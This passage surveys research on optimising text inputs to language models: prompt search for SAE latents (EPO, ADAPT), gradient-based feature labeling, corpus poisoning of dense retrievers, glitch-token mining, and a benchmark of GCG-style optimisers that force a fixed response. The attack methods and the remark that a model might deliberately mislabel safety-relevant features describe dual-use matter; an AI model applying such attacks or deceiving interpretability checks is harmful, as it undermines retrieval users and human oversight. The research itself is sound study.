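Prompts that activate a latent sometimes show that its existing description is misleading. Neuronpedia, a public database of features, describes many latents using text written by a language model. Graham and colleagues found a misleading description of a latent that mostly responded to the number "1". The prompts GPT-4o wrote from this description barely activated the latent, while the EPO methods found prompts that activated it strongly.

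Schulz and Fallows (2025), in *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent*, optimise the label that describes a feature. They define a good label as one that lets a reader predict which words in a text activate the feature. They use Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reader, prompting it to judge whether each word is an example of the concept named by the label. The model's logits for "1" and "0" give the probability of a yes.

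The label is a softmax mixture of tokens, as in the earlier relaxations. Gradient descent adjusts the mixture, with weights p, to minimise

accuracy loss + λ₁ · (−Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ) + λ₂ · Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ/qⱼ).

The accuracy loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the right answer. The second term is the entropy of the weights, which is 0 when one token has all the weight and 0.69 when two tokens share it equally. It pushes the mixture towards a single token that a person can read. In the third term, q is the model's prediction for the label's position, so the term penalises tokens that would be unlikely there.

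Schulz and Fallows tested this on artificial features that are 1 for some words and 0 for the rest. For a feature that marks animals, the weight settled on "animal" after about 500 steps. For numbers it settled on "number", and for Chinese text on the Chinese word for "Chinese", although the prompt was in English. For mammals it settled on "mamm". The token "mammals" is in the vocabulary but never gained much weight. This doesn't show that "mammals" is a worse label, because a relaxation can miss the best token, as happened with B in the toy example.

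An earlier attempt at the mammal feature gave "animal" because of the training examples. Half of each batch consisted of words that activated the feature, and the other half contained few other animals. If 4% of the inactive words were frogs or birds, "animal" would be wrong on only 2% of the batch, so its loss would be close to that of "mammal". Adding many animals that were not mammals fixed the problem.

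The search failed on a palindrome feature for a different reason. It returned "a" because the model could not reliably recognise palindromes, even when given the correct label.

The method does not ask a language model to propose a feature's meaning. Schulz and Fallows see this as a safeguard, because a model with harmful aims might deliberately mislabel features that matter for safety. The safeguard is only partial, since the same model could misjudge the examples on purpose. The experiments cover only one-token labels and simple artificial features, and the researchers adjusted the settings for each case, with learning rates ranging from 0.03 to 0.5. Each label needs its own optimisation, so the method takes more compute than asking a model directly.

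### ADAPT

Cardoso and colleagues returned to optimising inputs and designed ADAPT to address GCG's weaknesses. Their repeated runs had shown that GCG's result depends on both the starting prompt and the random choices GCG makes. ADAPT first runs a separate search for starting prompts, then develops several groups of prompts separately.

ADAPT's first stage uses beam search without gradients. It begins with 5,000 one-token sequences, appends tokens to which the model assigns high probability and keeps the sequences that activate the latent most. Appending alone would often fail because the score is the latent's activation at the last token. If the latent responded only to "foo", the search would produce "foo foo foo" and never improve the earlier tokens. So ADAPT also inserts likely tokens in the middle of sequences.

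The second stage runs for 25 steps on prompts in three groups. Each step goes as follows:

1. Choose at random, with equal probability, between two ways of changing prompts. One is a swap from GCG's gradient shortlist. The other is a swap that draws the new token from the model's own prediction at that position, which needs no gradient.
2. Make variants of every prompt and compute their activations, minus a fluency penalty.
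3. Keep the two best prompts from each group.
4. Fill the remaining places with the variants that improve most on their group's previous best, up to a limit per group.

The search has places for 10 prompts before a gradient step and 20 before a step without gradients, because steps without gradients take less compute. Reserving places for each group stops slight variations of one prompt from crowding out other prompts. The fluency penalty starts near zero and rises along an S-shaped curve to a maximum weight of 3, so it hardly restricts the early search.

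### ADAPT's results and the comparison with EPO

The main test used 486 latents of Gemma 2 2B, 81 from each of six layers. Cardoso and colleagues chose latents that vary in how often they activate, how many different tokens activate them and how concentrated their activation is within a text. They compared ADAPT with GCG, EPO and BEAST, a beam search that only appends tokens. A run took about 80 seconds.

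The table shows how often the method in each row reached a higher activation than the method in each column. The scores exclude any fluency penalty.

| | GCG | BEAST | EPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 70.4% | 84.0% | 78.6% |
| GCG | – | 56.4% | 63.2% |
| BEAST | 43.6% | – | 50.2% |

ADAPT's average activation, relative to the best dataset example, matched or exceeded every other method's in all six layers. GCG did well in early layers and worse in later ones, where BEAST slightly overtook it. GCG and BEAST often failed on different latents, which supports combining them. Cardoso and colleagues mostly tested GCG's weaknesses rather than removing ADAPT's parts one at a time, so it's unclear how much each part contributes.

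Cardoso and colleagues also caution against reading too much into EPO's low score. EPO's prompts all compete with each other and quickly become minor variations on one prompt with different levels of fluency. Cardoso and colleagues compare this to a single GCG run that spends extra compute on fluency, whereas their version of GCG ran six independent prompts and reported the best. EPO also received no credit for fluency, although it optimised for it.

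The settings probably put EPO at a further disadvantage. It ran for 50 steps with six prompts in this test, compared with 300 steps and eight prompts in Thompson and colleagues' experiments.

Differences in method help explain why EPO beat GCG on 92% of latents in *ContextBench* but lost to it on 63% in Cardoso and colleagues' study. *ContextBench* counted only prompts within a range of fluency and ran GCG with one prompt at a time, while Cardoso and colleagues counted every prompt and took the best of GCG's six. Neither result shows which search is better in general.

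ADAPT can also look for text that activates two latents together. Adding the two activations would allow a search to raise one and ignore the other, so Cardoso and colleagues maximise

(a^0.1 + b^0.1)^10,

where a and b are the activations. Activations of 10 and 0 give a score of 10, while 5 and 5 give 5,120. For one latent that responds to Marvel films and another that responds to magnets, the search found a prompt containing "Stark magnet", after the character Tony Stark. Some pairs have no such solution, for example if each latent responds to a different token at the same position.

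### Does a better gradient rank mean a better swap?

GCG relies on its shortlist, so Cardoso and colleagues tested whether tokens with better slopes raise a latent's activation more. They took 50 latents and, for each, the best and worst of GCG's six runs. At each step of these saved runs, they generated 64 swaps from the 1,024 tokens with the best slopes and another 64 from the model's predictions. They then ran the model on every swap and recorded the slope rank of each swap that raised the activation.

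Within the gradient shortlist, improvements were almost equally common at every rank, so a swap's rank was a poor predictor of whether it would help. But the swaps near the top included some of the largest improvements and gave a disproportionate share of the total increase in activation.

The shortlist may still be better than a random sample, despite the even spread. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so even the lowest-ranked token on the list is in the top 0.4%. When Cardoso and colleagues sampled from the whole vocabulary instead, tokens with better slopes produced more improvements.

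Many of the improving swaps drawn from the model's predictions used tokens that ranked near the top by gradient, but a second group, mostly punctuation and formatting, ranked at the very bottom. A search that uses only the gradient's shortlist would never try this second group. That is a good reason for ADAPT to alternate between gradient-based and prediction-based swaps, although the experiment doesn't show how much alternating adds to the final activation.

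### Whether prompts need to be fluent

Thompson and colleagues designed EPO to favour fluent inputs because a person has to interpret them. Graham and colleagues add that fluent inputs are more likely to occur when people use the model. Cardoso and colleagues doubt that a fluency penalty is necessary and tested two ways it might help.

The penalty may help the search avoid poor local minima among gibberish inputs. To test this, they ran GCG on 50 latents, chosen to include many that are difficult for GCG, with penalty weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9. Larger weights lowered the activation, so the penalty made the search worse.

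The penalty might still make prompts easier to understand, so three people, one of them an author of the paper, rated prompts for 60 latents. For each latent, they saw an explanation, the strongest dataset examples and three prompts in random order: one from GCG, one from GCG with a penalty weight of 1, and one from ADAPT. They rated each prompt from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matched the examples). The raters agreed moderately well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

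The penalty did not significantly change GCG's ratings. ADAPT's prompts rated significantly higher than the others. For plain GCG, the correlation between activation and rating was 0.645. The great majority of prompts that beat the best dataset example were interpretable, even when the surrounding text was strange.

These results weaken the case for fluency but don't refute EPO's approach. The rating test used one fixed penalty weight, whereas EPO searches over several because no single weight suits every feature. Latents in Gemma's later layers often have much higher activations than those in earlier layers, so a weight of 1 may have little effect for some latents and a large effect for others.

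The raters also knew which pattern to look for. Spotting a known pattern in a jumble of words is easier than working out an unknown one, and Thompson and colleagues wanted readable text for the harder task. The test therefore shows that fluency isn't necessary for recognising a known pattern, but it doesn't show whether fluency helps people discover an unknown one.

ADAPT's higher ratings don't settle the question either, because they could come from higher activation, more natural text or both. ADAPT draws many of its tokens from the model's own predictions, which favours natural text from the start, and it penalises unnatural text late in the search.

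Measuring fluency is less controversial. Graham and colleagues had five people rate 80 rewritten sentences for fluency, and the average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with negative cross-entropy. But repeating a word can lower cross-entropy without making text more fluent, so *ContextBench* excludes prompts with very low cross-entropy as well as very high.

### What a high activation shows

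Finding a prompt that strongly activates a feature doesn't prove that the feature responds only to such text, or that it usually responds to it. For example, a search for the "example" neuron's maximum activation finds phrases about examples but misses the unrelated text that activates it at lower levels. Thompson and colleagues warn that the highest-activating prompts may not represent a feature's typical behaviour, and that a search can miss whole groups of prompts.

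Finding a pattern among the strongest inputs is also weak evidence that the feature has a meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues had pairs of people examine sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Both people found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, 82% of the sets that scored highest along a random direction, and 14% of the sets drawn at random.

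They attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ones farthest in any direction tend to resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the farthest sentences in a given direction differ from one dataset to another. Across the four datasets in the study, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

Optimisation is not limited to the text in a particular dataset, but its results depend on the starting prompt. It can also produce high scores for directions with no known meaning, as EPO did for random directions in Pythia-12B. Running a search from many starting points helps in much the same way as using several datasets. If the runs return the same idea in different words, as many runs did for the "example" neuron, that idea is more likely to describe the feature.

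SAE latents are more promising than random directions, because SAE training favours features that are active on few inputs. The human ratings support this for the latents that Cardoso and colleagues tested. But they found that activation correlated with a match to dataset examples, so a prompt that correctly revealed a meaning absent from the dataset could receive a low rating. Graham and colleagues found a latent with such a meaning. Its dataset examples suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but prompts about famous people from the past activated it more.

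Checking an interpretation also requires inputs that should leave the feature inactive. For example, the strongest inputs for Schulz and Fallows's mammal feature would all be mammals, which fits the labels "mammal" and "animal" equally well. To distinguish the two labels, one has to test animals that aren't mammals, such as frogs or birds.

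## 2024 to 2026: how much the gradient tells, and which optimisers reach the lowest loss

A search that shortlists token swaps by gradient depends on the gradient ranking helpful swaps highly. In the tests behind ADAPT, which targeted features inside a model, a swap's rank on the shortlist hardly predicted whether it would help, although some of the largest improvements came from swaps near the top. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) found the gradient's ranking more informative on another kind of model.

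### How often the gradient finds the best swap

Su and colleagues worked with dense retrievers, which are networks that search a collection of text. A retriever turns a question and every passage in the collection into vectors. It then returns the passages whose vectors have the largest dot products with the question's vector. The optimisation task was to find a 30-token passage that ranks highly for as many questions as possible, as a spammer might want to do. For training questions q₁, …, q_N, the loss of a passage a is

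L(a) = −(1/N) Σᵢ E_q(qᵢ) · E_p(a),

where E_q and E_p are the networks that turn questions and passages into vectors.

The gradient's linear estimate ranked the truly best token swap first only 9% of the time, but placed it in the top ten 58% of the time. In a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, a random order would put the best token in the top ten about 0.03% of the time. So a search that accepts the top-ranked token unchecked will usually miss the best swap, but one that runs the model on the top ten will find it more often than not. These figures are best treated as rough, because the caption that reports them doesn't specify the retriever or the number of swaps.

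Su and colleagues also tested how many forward passes the gradient ranking saves. Their search picks a random position, tests n replacements there and accepts the best one if it lowers the loss. They call the gradient-based version HotFlip, but it computes each candidate's actual loss, as AutoPrompt does. On Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries, 30 candidates per step chosen by gradient did as well as 900 chosen at random.

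Their own method, Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent (AGGD), tests the top five tokens at each of the passage's 30 positions, instead of the top 150 at one position. If none of them lowers the loss, the next step tests the tokens ranked sixth to tenth at each position, and so on. AGGD therefore never retests candidates it has already rejected, whereas a search that picks positions at random can.

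The table compares the methods after 2,000 steps with 150 candidates each. It shows how often the optimised passage appeared in the top 20 results for new questions, in a collection of 10,000 passages.

| Retriever | Random tokens, one position | Top tokens by gradient, one position | Top tokens by gradient, all positions (AGGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 80.2% | 91.1% | 92.5% |
| Contriever-MS | 32.5% | 58.4% | 63.5% |
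| ANCE | 31.0% | 65.7% | 80.9% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 3.7% | 5.4% | 6.9% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.2% |

How much the gradient helps varies a lot between retrievers. Using it more than doubled the success rate on ANCE, while random swaps alone reached 80% on Contriever. On the two DPR models, all three methods mostly failed. Spreading candidates over all positions, instead of using one random position, clearly helped only on ANCE. On the other retrievers, the gain was within the variation between runs.

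Su and colleagues also compared the three methods on a single step. For each of 400 passages, they collected 150 candidates from each method and checked which method had found the best one overall. On Contriever, AGGD had found it more than 85% of the time, and the search at one random position less than 13% of the time. This gap mainly reflects which positions were searched rather than the gradient's accuracy, because a search that looks at only one of 30 positions will usually miss the best swap even if it ranks the tokens there perfectly.

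### Trusting the estimate only nearby

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, tried to make the linear estimate more accurate instead of testing more candidates. They argue that AutoPrompt and GCG need large batches because both methods apply this first-order estimate to tokens far from the current one, where it is unreliable. They therefore consider only the current token's nearest neighbours.

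They used this to look for glitch tokens, which are tokens like " SolidGoldMagikarp" that a model fails to repeat when asked. The score for a token is the entropy of the model's prediction at the point where it should repeat the token, which is high when the model is unsure. Each step goes as follows:

1. Compute the entropy at the current token and its gradient with respect to that token's embedding.
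2. Find the 32 nearest tokens among those not yet tested, and estimate the entropy of each from the gradient.
3. Run the model on the eight tokens with the highest estimates and record which of them are glitch tokens.
4. Move to whichever of the eight has the highest exact entropy.

GlitchMiner found an average of 612 glitch tokens among the first 1,000 it tested on each of ten models. Magikarp, which looks for unusual embeddings and uses no gradients, averaged 554. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, however, Magikarp found 664 in the first 1,000 and GlitchMiner 568, though GlitchMiner had overtaken it by 2,000.

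GlitchMiner found fewer glitch tokens when Wu and colleagues stopped limiting its search to neighbouring tokens. Larger neighbourhoods also generally worsened its results, while testing one token per step instead of eight still worked well. Wu and colleagues conclude that the linear estimate becomes less accurate with distance.

That conclusion is plausible, but these tests don't establish it, because they count glitch tokens and don't measure the error of the estimate. Glitch tokens tend to cluster in embedding space, as Rumbelow and Watkins had found in GPT-J. Once the search has found one, its neighbours are likely to include others, so staying nearby would help even if the gradient were useless. A comparison with a search that chooses neighbours at random would show how much of the improvement comes from the gradient.

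The method may also suit glitch tokens better than ordinary ones. In models where glitch tokens cluster near the centre of the embeddings, their nearest neighbours are close. Typical tokens have no close neighbours, so a prompt search restricted to neighbours would still make large jumps.

Straight-line distance isn't always the right criterion either. In the toy example, C is 2.24 from A and B is 3.16 from A, so a search from A that considers only the nearest neighbour would test C and exclude B, the best token. The estimate's error is also larger for C (37) than for B (18), even though C is closer.

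### Fourteen optimisers with equal compute

A more accurate estimate is useful only if it leads to a lower final loss. In *An Open Framework for Unifying and Advancing Discrete Text Optimization*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) presented a software toolbox called *TROPT* and used it to compare 14 optimisers under the same conditions. Earlier papers had tested their methods on different models and objectives, so their claims of improvement were hard to compare.

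Each run optimised 20 tokens that followed a request, starting from random tokens. The loss was the negative log-probability of a fixed response, for which Zou and colleagues designed GCG. Each optimiser had 180 runs, covering 15 requests with three random starts each on four open models with 8 to 26 billion weights. Each run was limited to 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, roughly the compute of one standard GCG run.

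For each combination of model, request and random start, Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked the optimisers from 1 to 14 by the lowest loss they reached, then averaged the ranks. By their statistical test, two optimisers differ significantly if their average ranks are more than 1.48 apart.

HotFlip came last, significantly behind every other method. HotFlip here is the original idea of accepting the swap with the best linear estimate without checking its actual loss. GBDA and PEZ, the two relaxations in the comparison, also did poorly, as did two beam searches that build a prompt from a language model's predictions. The best methods were PAL and MAC, both variants of GCG. The table also includes RAL, a version of PAL that doesn't use gradients.

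| Optimiser | How it shortlists tokens | Candidates per step | Approximate steps per run | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | Current gradient | 128 | 2,000 | 3 |
| MAC | Running average of gradients | 256 | 1,000 | 3.5 |
| GCG | Current gradient | 512 | 500 | 4.5 |
| RAL | Random numbers | 32 | 8,000 | 5 |

The compute limit determines how many steps each method runs. GCG usually runs 500 steps with 512 candidates per step, which takes about 256,000 forward passes, and the other methods use about the same total in smaller batches. Backward passes add little to this total, since GCG needs only one for every 512 candidates.

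### What PAL and MAC change

PAL makes small changes to how GCG samples candidates. It was designed for models whose gradients are unavailable, and uses gradients from a second model instead. In this comparison the gradients came from the target model itself, so PAL was a modified GCG with a quarter as many candidates per step.

Smaller batches may explain much of PAL's success. The best of 128 candidates is usually somewhat worse than the best of 512, but PAL can make four swaps in the time GCG makes one. It also computes a new gradient after each swap, so its shortlists are less likely to be out of date. Running GCG with 128 candidates would show whether PAL's other changes contribute anything, but Ben-Tov and Sharif did not do this.

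MAC adds momentum, a standard technique in gradient descent. It ranks tokens by a running average of the gradients from successive steps,

mₜ = μ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − μ) gₜ,

where gₜ is the gradient at step t. With μ = 0.6, the value in the comparison, each gradient counts 60% as much as the one after it. The average describes the loss around several recent prompts, not just the current one. ARCA averages gradients for a similar reason, but it has to compute 32 new gradients for each update, while MAC reuses old ones.

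The toy example shows how this can help. Suppose the search always accepts the token with the lowest slope. From A it moves to C, and without momentum it then returns to A and continues to alternate. The gradients at A and C are (−2, −18) and (0, 18), so they disagree strongly about y, while only the one at A favours moving right. With μ = 0.8, the average at C is proportional to

0.8 (−2, −18) + (0, 18) = (−1.6, 3.6).

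The slopes for A, B and C are then 0, −1.2 and 5.6, so the search moves to B. The gradients' opposing y components have mostly cancelled, so the small push to the right decides the ranking. With μ = 0.6, the older gradient has too little weight, so the search still alternates between A and C.

PAL and MAC change different parts of GCG, so Ben-Tov and Sharif combined PAL's settings with MAC's momentum. In a comparison that included all three, the hybrid had an average rank of 3.26, against 3.49 for PAL and 4.03 for MAC. These differences are not statistically significant.

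### Replacing the gradient with random numbers

RAL follows the same procedure as PAL but shortlists tokens at random instead of using the gradient, so only the exact losses guide the search. It still did about as well as GCG, which has full access to the gradient.

HotFlip, by contrast, uses the gradient but never checks the exact loss. It needs only one forward and one backward pass per step, so the same compute allows tens of thousands of steps, yet it still finished last. A search without the gradient would do much better than one without exact loss checks.

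PAL beat RAL by about two ranks, a statistically significant difference, which suggests that the gradient still helps. But PAL tested 128 candidates per step and RAL tested 32, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the gradient alone. Random search may work best with small batches, in which case the smaller batch suited RAL. Running both methods with several batch sizes would separate the effect of the gradient from that of batch size.

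RAL's result is compatible with Su and colleagues' finding that random choice needs 30 times as many candidates as choice by gradient, because they compared searches with the same number of steps. In that comparison, a random search can compensate for the lack of a gradient only by testing more candidates per step, which is inefficient because each further candidate adds less than the one before. The best of 30 random swaps is, on average, in the top 3% of all swaps, and the best of 900 is in the top 0.1%. RAL tests few candidates per step and takes 16 times as many steps as GCG, so it can accumulate many modest improvements.

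The kind of model may also matter. Su and colleagues found large differences even among retrievers, and the gradient could be less informative for a chat model's long response than for a retriever's dot product. This is still a guess, because neither study measured both the accuracy of the gradient's ranking and the final loss under the same conditions.

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that predicts the input gradient from the model's hidden states and so avoids the backward pass. This would save little compute in methods like GCG, where evaluating candidates takes up nearly all of it.

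### How far the ranking holds

Ben-Tov and Sharif compared generated responses with the targets to check whether optimisers that rank well by loss also bring the model's output closer to the target. The two could differ because the loss is computed with the model reading the target's own tokens, whereas during generation it reads its own output and may diverge from the target early. Optimisers with better average ranks by loss also produced responses that shared more words and phrases with the target, with a rank correlation of 0.96 between the two orderings.

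Their implementation of GCG seems sound. They compared it with nanoGCG, a widely used version, on 45 runs with identical settings. The average loss was 0.60 for theirs and 0.63 for nanoGCG, but the average run took 60 minutes with theirs and 149 with nanoGCG. A comparison by running time could therefore reflect the quality of the programming instead of the algorithm. Counting arithmetic operations avoids this problem, but it doesn't account for graphics processors being most efficient with large batches. RAL's 8,000 small steps may therefore take longer than GCG's 500 large ones.

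The order of the top optimisers is less certain than the differences between families. An earlier version of the study ranked optimisers by their final loss and gave GCG a rank of about 5, significantly behind both PAL and MAC. The revised version uses the lowest loss reached at any point in a run, which moves GCG up to about 4.5 and leaves only PAL significantly ahead. The new criterion may favour GCG because GCG's published form can end on a worse prompt than one it found earlier.

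PAL's remaining lead over GCG is only just statistically significant. The test also treats all 180 runs as independent, when they are 60 combinations of model and request, each run from three random starts. With only 60 independent results, the difference required for significance would rise from 1.48 to about 2.6, which is more than PAL's lead. But averaging the three starts would also reduce noise, which could make the lead larger.

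Average ranks also leave out the size of the differences. An optimiser that wins every run by a tiny margin gets the same average rank as one that wins every run by a large margin.

The main results come from a single objective, so *TROPT* also includes a second comparison on four embedding models, which are similar to the retrievers in Su and colleagues' study. The task was to add 30 tokens to a passage so that its vector pointed in nearly the same direction as the average vector of a set of questions. The optimisers ranked in much the same order as in the first comparison, with a rank correlation of 0.94. PAL again led with an average rank of 2.31, followed by MAC with 2.48 and GCG with 3.14. Because there were fewer runs, average ranks had to differ by more than 2.03 to be significant, so the second comparison supports placing these three near the top but not the order among them.

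Comparing the beam searches with methods that use all the permitted compute also seems unfair, because the beam searches stop once they have chosen all 20 tokens, after using less than a tenth of it. Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore recalculated the ranking at smaller limits, down to a thirtieth of the original. The beam searches moved up, because they reach a fairly low loss quickly, but they were still behind PAL, MAC and RAL. Restarting them with the unused compute might have improved their results further, but nobody tried this.

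Tuning is a greater weakness, because most optimisers ran with the settings from their original papers, which had used other models and often other tasks. One gradient-free method tested 1,024 candidates per step instead of its usual 8,192. GBDA started from random tokens, although Guo and colleagues had designed it to make small changes to an existing text. Ben-Tov and Sharif acknowledge that no one has yet compared the optimisers with settings tuned for each model and task. If results depend this much on details, it makes sense to search for better ones automatically. Ben-Tov and Sharif cite *Claudini* (2026) as an example of AI agents discovering new optimisers.

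The extra forward passes that Wen and colleagues avoided when they compared PEZ with simpler methods turn out to be a good use of compute. Under this limit, PEZ had enough compute for tens of thousands of gradient steps, so too few steps is unlikely to explain its rank. But the poor results for relaxations apply only to GBDA and PEZ, which date from 2021 and 2023. The tests under this limit did not include projected gradient descent or SODA, newer relaxations that did well against GCG in their own papers. Whether they would beat PAL with the same number of operations is an open question.
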